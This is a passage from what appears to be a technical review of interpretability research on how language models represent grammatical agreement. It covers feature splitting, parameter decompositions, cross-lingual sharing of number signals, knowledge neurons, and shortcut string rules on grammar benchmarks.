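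Splitting may well affect the published feature circuits. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activations have coordinates, or 32,768 features for each set of activations. Counting the plural-subject features in one model at several dictionary sizes would show directly how much of an agreement circuit's size comes from splitting, but no one has published such a count.

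### Subcomponents that do not multiply

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that VPD, their method for dividing weight matrices into subcomponents, avoids splitting because the model must still work when any combination of unimportant subcomponents is removed. In the invented example, suppose one subcomponent reads $p$ and writes a signal for plural verbs. It could be divided into a "people" piece that reads $(p + h - v)/2$ and a "vehicles" piece that reads $(p - h + v)/2$. The two pieces add up to the original, as VPD requires, so that requirement alone does not rule out the split.

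| Input | Broad piece | "People" piece | "Vehicles" piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| "boys" ($p + h$) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "cars" ($p + v$) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "boy" ($h$) | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| "car" ($v$) | 0 | −½ | ½ |

The division makes the result worse, although it looks ideal on plural nouns, where each noun activates only its own piece. On singular nouns the pieces cancel, so if VPD removes only the "vehicles" piece on "boy", a signal of ½ for a plural verb remains after a singular subject. VPD therefore has to mark both pieces as important on "boy", where the broad piece was not important at all before the division.

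To test the claim, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their four-layer model with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 subcomponents of their main decomposition. They counted a subcomponent as live if it was active at least once per million tokens. All four runs had between 6,500 and 7,000 live subcomponents, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. They also trained transcoders on the same model with about 4,000 and 32,000 features. Nearly all of those features were live at both sizes, and comparing their directions indicated that the larger transcoders had mostly split the smaller ones' features.

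This is the best evidence so far that the number of parts can be a property of the model rather than of the method. But it comes from one model with 67 million weights, though Bushnaq and colleagues report the same pattern in toy models and in a smaller model trained on simple stories. The count also depends on the definition of "live". The main decomposition has 9,972 live subcomponents by another criterion, an average importance above one in a million. And even if the total for the whole model is stable, agreement might take up one subcomponent or several hundred.

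The larger problem is that the subcomponents VPD marks as unimportant may matter. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71. Keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, about 205 per token, raises the loss to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. A longer search for damaging combinations of masks finds ones that change the output far more, as the earlier KL divergence figures showed. If the model uses some of the subcomponents that VPD marks as unimportant, the true number per token is higher than 205. The total of 6,500 to 7,000 could also be wrong, since a decomposition that withstood the longer search might divide the weights differently.

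### Features that change with the training run

If features are parts of the model, two autoencoders trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in ten models by training autoencoders with different random seeds. They counted a feature as shared if the other autoencoder had one in a similar direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In the five worst-affected models, 47–63% of all features were shared, but only 5–11% of the 50 most important ones were, measured by how much zeroing each feature harmed the language model's predictions.

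They attribute this reversal to massive activations, which are so large that one direction in the middle layers can account for up to 99.9% of the variance. Suppose the autoencoder has to rebuild a value of 100 along that direction, $m$. It could use one feature that points along $m$, or two that contribute $50m + 50q$ and $50m - 50q$, where $q$ is almost any other direction. The $q$ parts cancel, so the reconstruction is just as good. Zeroing one of the two features then leaves the other's $q$ part uncancelled, which the language model would never normally encounter, so the feature looks extremely important. Because $q$ is arbitrary, the next training run will probably use a different one.

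Delisle and Tan propose two corrections. One removes features that are partly aligned with $m$ from the ranking. The other trains the autoencoder on activations without the $m$ component and adds that component back to the output. They tested both on agreement by choosing five features from the top 50 in each ranking and patching them from a sentence with a different subject. They counted a set of five as successful if this patch switched the preference between "is" and "are" and a patch from a sentence in which only another noun had changed did not.

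| Model | Original ranking | Aligned features excluded | Autoencoder retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64–65% | 64–65% | 64–65% |

The original rankings contained no useful set of five features in three of the four models, so a circuit built from them would have listed the wrong components. The corrected rates are still low in GPT-2 and Qwen. Those models may still have features for grammatical number, because the test covered only one middle layer and only features that matter for prediction in general. A search aimed at agreement would probably do better.

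The same problem probably did not distort Marks and colleagues' circuits. Pythia-70M is not among the seven models where the most important features recur less often than the rest. The problem also disappeared when Delisle and Tan used the older type of autoencoder that Marks and colleagues used, which penalises the sum of activations. A ranking based on pairs of sentences also leaves out any feature that has the same value in both, which probably excludes most massive activations.

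Even after the corrections, only 44–68% of all features recurred in another run. A statement such as "the model uses 90 features for agreement" is therefore partly about the autoencoder used, and another autoencoder might produce a similar number of features but a different set.

### Inside a head and down to single weights

An attention head is a much larger unit than a neuron, and counting it as one component hides whatever divisions it has. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided heads with singular value decomposition, a standard way to write a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces whose directions are at right angles. For the matrices that determine what a head writes, and with a mask $m_k$ on each piece,

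$$W_V W_O = \sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top \quad\longrightarrow\quad \sum_k m_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

The masks take values between 0 and 1. Training makes as many masks as possible small while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. A masked direction receives its input from an altered version of the sentence, so the head's output stays within a normal range. Ahmad and colleagues applied this method to three tasks: naming the person who receives an object, choosing "he" or "she", and completing a range of years. A small share of the directions was enough to reproduce the behaviour. Some heads that earlier researchers had described as having one function, such as copying a name to the output, had several overlapping functions.

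They did not test agreement, but the single number direction in Pythia-1B's main agreement head fits their account. The head's other dimensions may serve other purposes, so "one head" overstates how much of the model the mechanism occupies. But the two methods may find different directions. Yao and colleagues trained their direction to control the verb, whereas singular vectors depend only on the weights. Singular vectors also have to be at right angles to each other, and there is no obvious reason for a model's functions to be arranged that way.

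A head can also be too small a unit. The second attention layer of Bushnaq and colleagues' model has six heads, while VPD finds 386 live subcomponents in the layer's four matrices. Every query and key subcomponent spans more than one head, so attention to syntax boundaries is spread over nearly the whole layer. The layer might therefore count as 6 parts or 386, and the subcomponents are not subdivisions of the heads.

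At the other extreme, the unit is a single weight. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether one short description can capture when a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero, collected the text where the predictions changed most, and had a language model write small programs to recognise such text. They then restored the weight only at the positions a program selected. A weight passed if this undid at least 75% of the ablation's effect and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The program also had to select no more than half of all positions, since a program that selected every position would undo the whole effect.

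The models included two weight-sparse transformers, in which training forces about 98–99% of the weights to be exactly zero. Averaged over ten samples of new text, 15% of the nonzero weights tested passed reliably in the sparse model trained on Python code, and 9.6% in the one trained on simple stories. The figure was 1.5% in an ordinary model with the same architecture as the stories model, and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

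The two story models show that the training method can change which unit is informative. But even in the sparse models, most non-zero weights had no adequate short description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled only MLP weights and did not look for weights involved in agreement. A description of when a weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking", does not fully explain what the weight does there.

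### Parts of the model or descriptions of it

These results may mean that a trained model has parts of its own and that some unit, perhaps one not yet invented, will match them. Bushnaq and colleagues lean towards this view. They call pieces that meet their four aims strong candidates for the network's "ground truth" mechanisms, provided one accepts that real networks have such mechanisms. The stable number of live subcomponents supports this view. So does the hundredfold difference between neurons and output coordinates, because the better unit is the one the network's activation function operates on, which there would be no reason to expect if all units were equally arbitrary.

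The other reading is that each unit gives a description suited to some purpose, just as a street map and a geological map can both be accurate. In a study by Marks and colleagues, features worked well for making a classifier rely less on gender. They had trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it relied heavily on gender. A person read the 67 features in its circuit and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession. Removing those raised accuracy from 61.9% to 88.5% on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The researchers could not try this with neurons because hardly any were interpretable, although by "neurons" they again meant output coordinates.

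Within a single analysis, the number of units can also change with the purpose. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* traced how a Llama model finds the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The search returned 257 neurons, from which the researchers chose 23 with clear descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the six groups altered the model's top answer. The six groups are good for explaining the reasoning steps, but the full set of 257 neurons is better for predicting the model's output.

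If the first reading is right and models have parts of their own, methods with different training objectives should converge on the same components, and the number of components should stay the same as capacity grows, in both large and small models. The components should also withstand a much stronger search for damaging masks than VPD's components now do. The second reading would gain support if the number kept changing with the dictionary size, the threshold and the penalties, and if several incompatible divisions predicted the effects of interventions equally well.

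An intermediate result is also possible, in which the model determines which directions are available for marking grammatical number and the method determines how to divide them up. Delisle and Tan cite work in which the subspaces spanned by features mostly recurred across training runs, though individual features often did not.

Agreement would be a good test because Yao and colleagues have already located the main components in Pythia-1B. Researchers could decompose that model with VPD several times, using different seeds and capacities, and train autoencoders of several sizes on the same activations. If every run had one component that read the plural direction at the subject, that component would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of the method. If the runs were equally faithful but one had a single plural component and another had twenty, the number of components would reflect how the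 model was described rather than the model itself.

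## Whether constructions and languages share components

A neuron that detects plural subjects might only help the model choose between "is" and "are", or it might also help the model write "these keys" instead of "this keys", or "themselves" instead of "itself". It might have the same effects in Spanish. Counting such neurons doesn't show how widely the model uses each one.

### Verbs, determiners and pronouns

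In English, a verb agrees with its subject, a determiner such as "this" or "these" agrees with its noun, and an anaphor such as "herself" or "themselves" agrees with the word it refers back to. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested whether models use the same units for these three kinds of agreement. They studied seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion weights, including GPT-2 XL, Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. Their sentences came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of 67 English grammatical phenomena.

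Their units are single coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not MLP neurons. For each phenomenon, they recorded the absolute value of every coordinate's activation at the last token of each sentence. They then ranked the coordinates by how reliably this value distinguished ungrammatical sentences from grammatical ones, and kept the top 1%, which is 768 of 76,800 coordinates in GPT-2 XL. When they repeated the search on two separate halves of each phenomenon's sentences, between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, depending on the phenomenon.

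| Sets of units compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Two determiner–noun phenomena | 68.9% |
| Two subject–verb phenomena | 40.3% |
| Two anaphor phenomena | 23.1% |
| Two different kinds of agreement | 15.3–23.2% |
| Agreement and another kind of grammar | 5.7–8.2% |
| Two random sets | 1% |

The three kinds of agreement therefore share more units with each other than with the rest of grammar. Phenomena that BLiMP groups together don't always share units. Those it lists under quantifiers, for example, have few in common, although each has a stable set of its own. There also seems to be no general grammar unit, since no coordinate in any model was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

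One control makes the result less clear. Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to this change overlapped with the agreement units by 13.3%, only slightly less than the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement and well above the overlaps between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word. The method also measures activations at the end of the sentence, after any mistake has occurred, so it is better suited to finding components that detect mistakes than components that help the model avoid them.

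The ablation results are mixed as well. Setting a phenomenon's top units to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop was 20.9 points in Gemma, but only 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. When the researchers set the units to an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.9 points for the top units and 5.8 for random ones, so most of the drop was not specific to the chosen units. They also tested each set of units only on the phenomenon used to select it. Showing that subject–verb agreement and anaphors depend on the same units would require ablating the units for one and testing the model on the other.

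### One number signal in English and Spanish

Research on different languages has gone a step further. In 2024, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, compared agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. They used sentences with a relative clause after the subject, where the model had to choose between forms such as "has" and "have". In both languages, activation patching picked out the same attention head, number 7 in layer 13. (The main agreement head in Pythia-1B has the same number, but this is a coincidence, because heads in separately trained models don't correspond by position.)

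The head's outputs differed mainly along one direction, with singular subjects at one end and plural subjects at the other. A neuron in the same layer's MLP reads this direction. Gemma's neurons can have large negative activations as well as positive ones, so this neuron can handle both singular and plural subjects. Its activation is positive after plural subjects, which promotes "are" and "were", and negative after singular subjects, which promotes "is", "has" and "was".

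Ferrando and Costa-jussà then took the direction $v$ that they had found with English sentences and changed the head's output $a$ on Spanish ones:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a \pm \alpha\, v_{\text{English}}$$

Adding the direction made the model prefer plural Spanish verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it had the reverse effect. In one example, "son" and "eran" (the plurals of "is" and "was") replaced "es" and "era" among the ten most likely tokens, while the rest stayed mostly the same. This is much better evidence of sharing than an overlap between two lists, because the later layers must be able to use the English signal while processing Spanish. But the researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ by trying values on a separate set of sentences, so the added signal may have been stronger than any the head normally produces.

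The last step differs more between the two languages, with the MLP in layer 17 contributing more in Spanish than in English. One of its neurons, active only after plural subjects, promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English, including Italian "abbiano" and Portuguese "terão". Gemma 2B therefore represents the subject's number in a form common to English and Spanish, but promotes the verb partly through neurons that promote verbs in only some languages. Some specialization by language is hard to avoid, since "are" and "son" are different tokens.

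Two other Gemma models had a similar head. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction reversed the model's preference after plural Spanish subjects but only weakened it after singular ones. Ferrando and Costa-jussà point out that one model family and two related languages are not enough for a general claim.

### Dozens of languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to 23 languages and to concepts such as gender and tense. They used Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English text, and Aya-23-8B, built for those 23 languages. For each concept and language, they trained a probe on the activations in the middle layer, then used attribution patching to find the 32 sparse-autoencoder features that most affected the probe's output.

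For some concepts, two languages' sets overlapped by up to 50%, measured as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. At 50%, the two languages share about 21 of their 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as large in Llama as in Aya, which was trained on a more balanced mixture of languages, so a model doesn't seem to need such a mixture to develop shared features.

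Ablating every feature that ranked highly in at least two languages reduced the probes' average accuracy in Llama to 61%. Ablating only the quarter of these features shared by the most languages reduced it to 64%. But these figures measure the effect on the probes, and a model does not necessarily use the information a probe detects. Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote. They had also trained the autoencoders mainly on English text, which makes an autoencoder less likely to learn features specific to Turkish or Hebrew, so the method may overstate how much is shared.

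In a translation experiment, researchers set one feature for number, gender or tense to a multiple of its highest normal activation while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed that property in the translation and usually left the other two unchanged. For some concepts, a single feature was often not enough to change the output, and the extreme values sometimes produced nonsense.

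*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) compares the attention heads involved in verb agreement across 29 languages, using models from five families. Each prompt gives a verb and a pronoun, as in "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", and the model has to supply "speaks". The researchers patched every attention head between prompts with different pronouns to measure its effect in each language, then correlated the heads' effects between languages within the same model.

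The maps were most alike for languages whose verbs change with the subject, such as Spanish with "hablo" and "habla" ("I speak" and "she speaks"). They were much less alike when one of the two languages did not mark agreement, such as Swedish, which uses "talar" for every subject. English marks agreement only in the third-person singular, and its maps were more similar to those of the inflecting languages there than for other subjects.

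The English result is useful because it makes a comparison within one language, so differences in vocabulary or in the amount of training text can't explain it. But it may only reflect noise. Where the verb form doesn't change, patching has little to restore, and a map of such small effects is likely to correlate poorly with any other map.

Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages distributed their attention similarly in both, with an average similarity of about 0.93. But they measured only the shares of attention that went to the pronoun, to the verb's infinitive and to everything else. By this measure, even languages with and without agreement look alike, with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 between their average profiles. The patching results are therefore more convincing than the attention results.

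Kryvosheieva and colleagues found less sharing across languages than within one. In Gemma-3-4B, English agreement units overlapped by 10.0% with Russian ones and by 2.2% with Chinese ones. The low Chinese figure is not surprising, because Chinese verbs don't agree with anything and the Chinese test sentences covered measure words and pronouns instead. They also compared subject–verb agreement units across 90 languages and found that the overlap between pairs ranged from none (Tamil and Breton) to 71.8% (Serbo-Croatian and Czech). Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical data, those with similar grammar tended to share more units. Closely related languages also share many words, which may explain part of this pattern.

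Agreement can also require different computations in different languages. In *A LSTM language model learns Hindi-Urdu case-agreement interactions*, Ozaki, Bhatt and Dillon explain that the Hindi-Urdu verb agrees with the most prominent noun phrase that has no case marker. In "Rahul-ne kitaab paṛhii thii" ("Rahul had read a book"), the subject has the marker "-ne", so the verb is feminine to match "kitaab" ("book"). If the object has a marker too, the verb takes a default masculine form. An attention head that always copied the subject's gender to the verb would fail in both cases whenever the verb needed a different gender. The LSTM that Ozaki and colleagues trained on Hindi predicted the right gender in 81% of cases, so even a fairly small network can learn much of this pattern. A model could use one signal for "feminine" in Spanish and Hindi and still need different components to decide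 which noun the verb agrees with.

### A detector for "it is" and "there are"

Some components have a much narrower scope than these. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, the query subcomponent 1.attn.q:308 activates strongly on most copula verbs (forms of "to be" and similar verbs such as "seem" and "remain"). From its activations alone, it looks like a detector for copula verbs.

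It is causally important in far fewer cases, mainly when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is hard to move on" or "there was a risk", and usually not after "she", "he" or "they". Linguists call the first construction expletive when "it" refers to nothing, and the second existential because it asserts that something exists.

The difference arises because a query subcomponent has an effect only if an earlier position has a matching key. Two key subcomponents match q:308. One, k:218, is active on every "it". The other, k:485, is most active on "there" and less active on "here" and "it". After "she", q:308 is active, but neither key is present for it to match. These interactions are strongest in head 3 of the layer and weaker in head 5.

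The pair q:308 and k:218 responds to the expletive "it", but also to "It is mine", where "it" refers to a particular thing. It sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. Bushnaq and colleagues call the pair "overzealous" and suggest that layer 1 may be too early, or the model too small, for a cleaner detector. A better description of the pair would be "a copula verb with 'it' somewhere before it", which only approximates a grammatical category.

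The two keys have overlapping functions. Mostly the same value subcomponents tend to be important with either key, but at least one seems to be important only with k:485. Distinguishing these constructions is probably useful because different text tends to follow them. For example, a noun phrase that introduces something new often follows "there is". Bushnaq and colleagues did not trace how later layers use the information, so the evidence supports a narrow detector but does not establish any particular effect on the next word.

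### "The princess lost her crown"

In the same study, Bushnaq and colleagues also traced a grammatical choice from input to output. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They found two main paths to this prediction, and neither by itself carries out the grammar rule that a possessive pronoun matches the gender of the person it refers to.

The first path starts at "princess". Two subcomponents in the first MLP pass information to a value subcomponent in the last attention layer, which helps move it to the position of "lost". An output subcomponent there raises the logit of "her". Ablating this output subcomponent changes the model's top prediction to "his". One of the path's early subcomponents is active on women's names and text about women, but also in unrelated contexts, including scientific ones.

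The query and key subcomponents in this path are active on almost every token, usually direct attention to the previous one, and have little to do with gender or pronouns. They work here because "princess" comes immediately before "lost". In "The princess suddenly lost her crown", the token before "lost" is "suddenly", so the model would presumably need another path, though Bushnaq and colleagues did not test such a sentence.

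The second path starts at "lost". Subcomponents that respond to verbs activate others in the third MLP, which raise the logits of pronouns. In "I'd like to do something like this", one of these subcomponents is strongly active on the first "like", a verb, and only weakly active on the second. Bushnaq and colleagues describe the path as promoting object pronouns, such as "her" in "saw her". This label is probably too narrow, because the "her" in "her crown" is possessive, and the same path appears when the model predicts "his", which is never an object pronoun.

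The correct word, "her", gets a high score because both paths add to its logit. The first path supplies only "female" and the second only makes a pronoun likely, so neither is enough to explain "her" on its own.

The two paths are also only a small part of the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues searched in two ways for the subcomponents needed to predict "her". In the easier search, the model still had to predict "her" when everything outside the chosen set was removed. In the harder one, it also had to do so under damaging combinations of partial removals.

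| Subcomponents in the set | Probability of "her", rest removed | Probability of "her", damaging removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six subcomponents correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two paths. By themselves, they also produce "her" after "The lady lost", with a higher probability than the full model gives it, because the set leaves out components that favour other words. But if only some of those components are removed, the probability of "her" falls sharply. Even the larger set lost some accuracy under damaging removals, so it probably isn't complete.

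For "The prince lost his crown", the harder search found 160 subcomponents. Of the 150 in the "princess" set, 95 appeared again at the same positions, including the path from "lost" but not the parts that carry "female". In the six-part version for "prince", the corresponding subcomponents are active in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Given the "princess" sentence and only these six subcomponents, the model predicted "his". Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something contradicts them, which would resemble the singular default in Pythia-70M.

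Most of the subcomponents for "her" therefore also help to produce "his", and the attention to the previous token helps with many other predictions. Few of these parts are specific to one sentence, but none applies to exactly the cases that the grammar book's rule covers.

### When two constructions use the same units

Overlap in components can be misleading. For example, if subject–verb agreement used the same query and key subcomponents as the attention in the "princess" path, the two choices would share components only because both need information from the previous token.

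Two constructions can also use the same coordinates for different signals. Suppose a model marks plural subjects with the direction $p$ and plural anaphors with the direction $q$, and each uses only the first two coordinates of the residual stream:

$$p = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\, 1,\, 0, \dots), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1,\, -1,\, 0, \dots), \qquad p \cdot q = 0$$

A list of the most active coordinates would contain the same two for both constructions, an overlap of 100%. But a neuron that reads $p$ receives nothing from $q$, so the model could use either signal without affecting the other. Kryvosheieva and colleagues' method can't distinguish these cases because it lists coordinates without their signs. Gidi and colleagues also ignore signs in their main comparison, so a head that helps in one language and hinders in another counts as similar.

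Overlap can even be evidence against a model using a grammatical rule. In *Understanding or Memorizing*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) studied the German words for "the", which depend on the noun's gender and case (its role in the sentence). The same word can have several functions. For example, "der" goes with masculine subjects and feminine indirect objects. For each pair of gender and case combinations, they trained a change to the model's weights to replace one article with another, such as "der" with "die" for subjects, and to leave all other combinations unchanged.

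Many changes meant for one setting also affected others, and changes for different settings acted on many of the same neurons. If the model computed gender and case separately and then chose the article, a change that concerned only subjects should not affect indirect objects. Drechsel and colleagues conclude that the models rely at least partly on associations with particular articles. They take shared units as a sign that the model does not keep grammatical categories apart, while Kryvosheieva and colleagues take them as a sign that agreement is a meaningful category for a model. Either reading can be right, depending on what the shared units do.

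### Swapping signals between constructions

A more direct test is to take a component's activation from one construction and put it into another. For agreement, a researcher could save a head's output on "The guards that liked the doctor" and substitute it for the same head's output on "The guard near the doctors". If the model encodes number the same way in both constructions, it should then give "are" a higher probability than "is".

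In the invented example from the account of necessity and sufficiency, head A contributes +3 of the +4 gap on the singular sentence and −3 of the −4 gap on its plural partner.

| Plural signal put into the singular sentence | Head's contribution | Gap | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same construction | −3 | −2 | 75% |
| From another construction, same encoding | −3 | −2 | 75% |
| From another construction, unrelated encoding | 0 | +1 | 37.5% |

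Even if the encodings are unrelated, the swap removes the original singular signal, so the score does not fall to zero. A score of about half the usual value may therefore mean only that the swap worked like an ablation. A reversal of the model's preference, as in the first two rows, is better evidence of a shared encoding.

Yao and colleagues' swaps between relative clauses and prepositional phrases in Pythia-1B passed this kind of test. Ferrando and Costa-jussà came close to doing the same across languages, but they added a direction at a strength they chose instead of swapping in the head's actual output.

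To test whether different kinds of agreement share components, a researcher could copy the plural signal that makes a model expect "keys" after "these" into "The key to the cabinet", just before the verb. If the model's preference shifted from "is" to "are", that would show that determiners and verbs share a number signal. If its preference didn't change, the overlap that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found would more likely come from detecting mistakes or unexpected words.

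The result would also depend on where the researcher made the swap. Swapping a late neuron that promotes "are" would work in almost any construction, because the neuron promotes "are" whatever earlier computation activated it. Swapping at the subject, or in the attention head that carries the subject's number, tests an earlier stage, but success there shows only that the constructions encode number alike. The model could still use separate components to find the right noun in each construction.

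## Whether a component carries a rule or a set of cases

When Yao and colleagues gave their circuit in Pythia-1B the values it has after a plural subject, the model preferred a plural verb even though the subject was singular. It is tempting to conclude that the circuit contains the English rule of agreement. The argument for that conclusion has two premises:

1. If a component, or a small set of components, is necessary and sufficient for a grammatical contrast, it implements the rule behind the contrast.
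2. Trained models contain such components.
3. Therefore, trained models learn mechanisms that match the rules of grammar.

A rule is a condition on general categories, such as "a plural subject takes a plural verb", and applies to every word in those categories. A model could instead store a large set of cases, in which "guards" goes with "are", "keys" goes with "are", and so on for thousands of nouns. It could also work by analogy, treating a new word like the most similar words it has seen.

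The claim that such components exist is roughly true. Yao and colleagues' circuit scores high on both measures, although its sufficiency is much lower when an adverb comes before the verb. It is more doubtful that a component with high scores carries a rule, because the scores measure how the component affects the output, not how the model computed the component's value.

### Good scores without a rule

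Suppose a component stores a list of eight singular and eight plural nouns and activates when the subject is one of the plural ones. It will score the same as a general plural detector on a test that uses only those 16 nouns. Yao and colleagues ruled out such a short list by testing new subject nouns, but the model had presumably seen those nouns in training, so a component that stored thousands of nouns would pass too.

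A component can also promote the right word without computing the condition for it, as the "an" neuron in GPT-2 Large may do. The best reply to this objection is to apply the premise to the whole path from subject to verb, not to one component. Yao and colleagues' circuit comes closer to covering that path because it includes neurons that detect plural nouns. But the signal those neurons amplify may come from the embeddings, where the model could store each noun's grammatical number separately.

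The model could still have a rule. It could combine a list of plural nouns with a general mechanism that applies to all of them, much as people have to learn that "children" is plural but then treat it like other plurals. The question is then which parts of the path are general.

### Two number neurons in BERT

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a language model stores a fact, such as the capital of Canada, in a few MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, used Dai and colleagues' search method to look for grammar in BERT. They had BERT predict the determiner in sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where "that" would be a mistake.

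For a neuron with activation $\bar{w}$, the search calculates

$$\alpha = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\gamma = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

where $P(w)$ is the probability of the right determiner when the neuron's activation is $w$. The second equality is the fundamental theorem of calculus. The score is therefore the probability that the right determiner loses if this neuron alone goes to zero, which makes it a measure of necessity and not of sufficiency. Niu and colleagues kept the neurons that scored highly across most prompts, adjusting the cutoff until between two and five remained.

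The search selected the same layer 9 neuron for every determiner–noun pair with "these" or "those", and a layer 10 neuron for 93% of pairs with "this" and 75% of pairs with "that". It never selected either neuron for pairs of the opposite grammatical number.

Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural determiners less likely and most singular ones more likely. The effect extended to words that were not used in the search, including "several", "both" and "every". We would expect this from a neuron that represents the category "plural".

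However, "scattered" also became less likely, although it is grammatical with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Similarly, the neuron treated "sole" as singular, although "sole breadwinners" is correct. "Scattered" is more common with plural nouns, and "sole" is more common with singular ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons follow patterns of co-occurrence, which resemble grammatical categories without matching them.

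The edit also rarely changed BERT's choice. The share of sentences in which BERT preferred the right determiner fell from 100% to 94.8% on the main set, and by only 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points on three related sets. The neurons influence the decision, but it must depend mostly on other components.

In another experiment, Niu and colleagues used rank-one model editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one MLP block so that a chosen phrase leads to a different output. They edited GPT-2 XL to write "is" instead of "are" after "The authors near the taxi drivers". The edited model also wrote "The authors near the dancers is", but still wrote "The pilots near the dancers are". They take this as a sign that the edit changed an association with particular words rather than knowledge of grammar.

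I find the ROME result less informative than the other two. ROME changes what the model does with one particular phrase, and researchers usually want an edit to leave unrelated facts alone. Even if a model followed a perfect agreement rule, such an edit could add an exception for "the authors" while the model still applied the rule to "the pilots".

The neuron could also respond to plural nouns in general and still promote "scattered", because that word is more common before them. A language model has to predict which words are likely, not just which are grammatical, and a clean plural signal would help with both. The neuron's consistent selection across plural pairs supports this reading, though those pairs contained ordinary nouns that BERT had probably seen many times.

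Niu and colleagues called for studies of whole circuits, including attention, and Yao and colleagues have since done this for subject–verb agreement. Niu and colleagues also suggested that one mechanism might underlie both grammar and factual recall, because their search found neurons for both in the same top layers. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for five tasks that test grammatical form with circuits for five that test the use of language. The two groups overlapped little, so mechanisms in the same layer do not necessarily share components. The circuits for form also overlapped little with each other, although they did better on each other's tasks than on the tasks that test use. This is evidence against a single set of components for all of grammar.

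### String rules that pass grammar tests

A model may also choose the right form by using a surface cue, a property of the text that happens to correlate with the right answer. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) tested how well simple rules about strings of words could pick the grammatical sentence from each pair in two benchmarks, BLiMP and Zorro. Zorro has an easier vocabulary, for models trained on speech to children.

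| Test | String rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zorro: verb after a prepositional phrase | The second word ends in "s" exactly when the third-last word is "are", "were" or "do" | 98.4% |
| Zorro: determiner next to its noun | The word after "these" or "those" ends in "s", and the word after "this" or "that" does not | 98.6% |
| Zorro: questions about part of an adverbial clause | The third-last word is "the" | 100% |
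| BLiMP: verb after a relative clause with an attractor | The number of words ending in "s" is odd | About 55% |
| BLiMP: verb after a noun phrase with an attractor | Choose the longer sentence | About 50% |

The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP, compared with 78.9% and 60.7% for BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on speech to children. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore not good evidence that a model has learned the grammar they are meant to test.

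But the researchers could look at the sentence templates when they wrote the rules, and they often wrote a separate rule for each test. Learning that the third-last word should be "the" wouldn't help a language model predict ordinary text. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks make it hard to show that models don't use these rules.

Their rules also did little better than chance on agreement in sentences with an attractor, which are the most relevant here. They point out that another simple rule, "agree with the first noun", would work on these BLiMP sentences because the subject always comes first. A model might learn this shortcut, since it works for many English sentences.

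Patching rules out many other cues. For example, "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet" have the same length and differ only in the subject, so a component that responds to sentence length would have the same value in both. Patching with such pairs does not rule out the shortcut of agreeing with the first noun. That shortcut also gives the right answer for "The guard near the doctors" and "The guard that the doctor liked", so Yao and colleagues' success on both constructions does not rule it out either.

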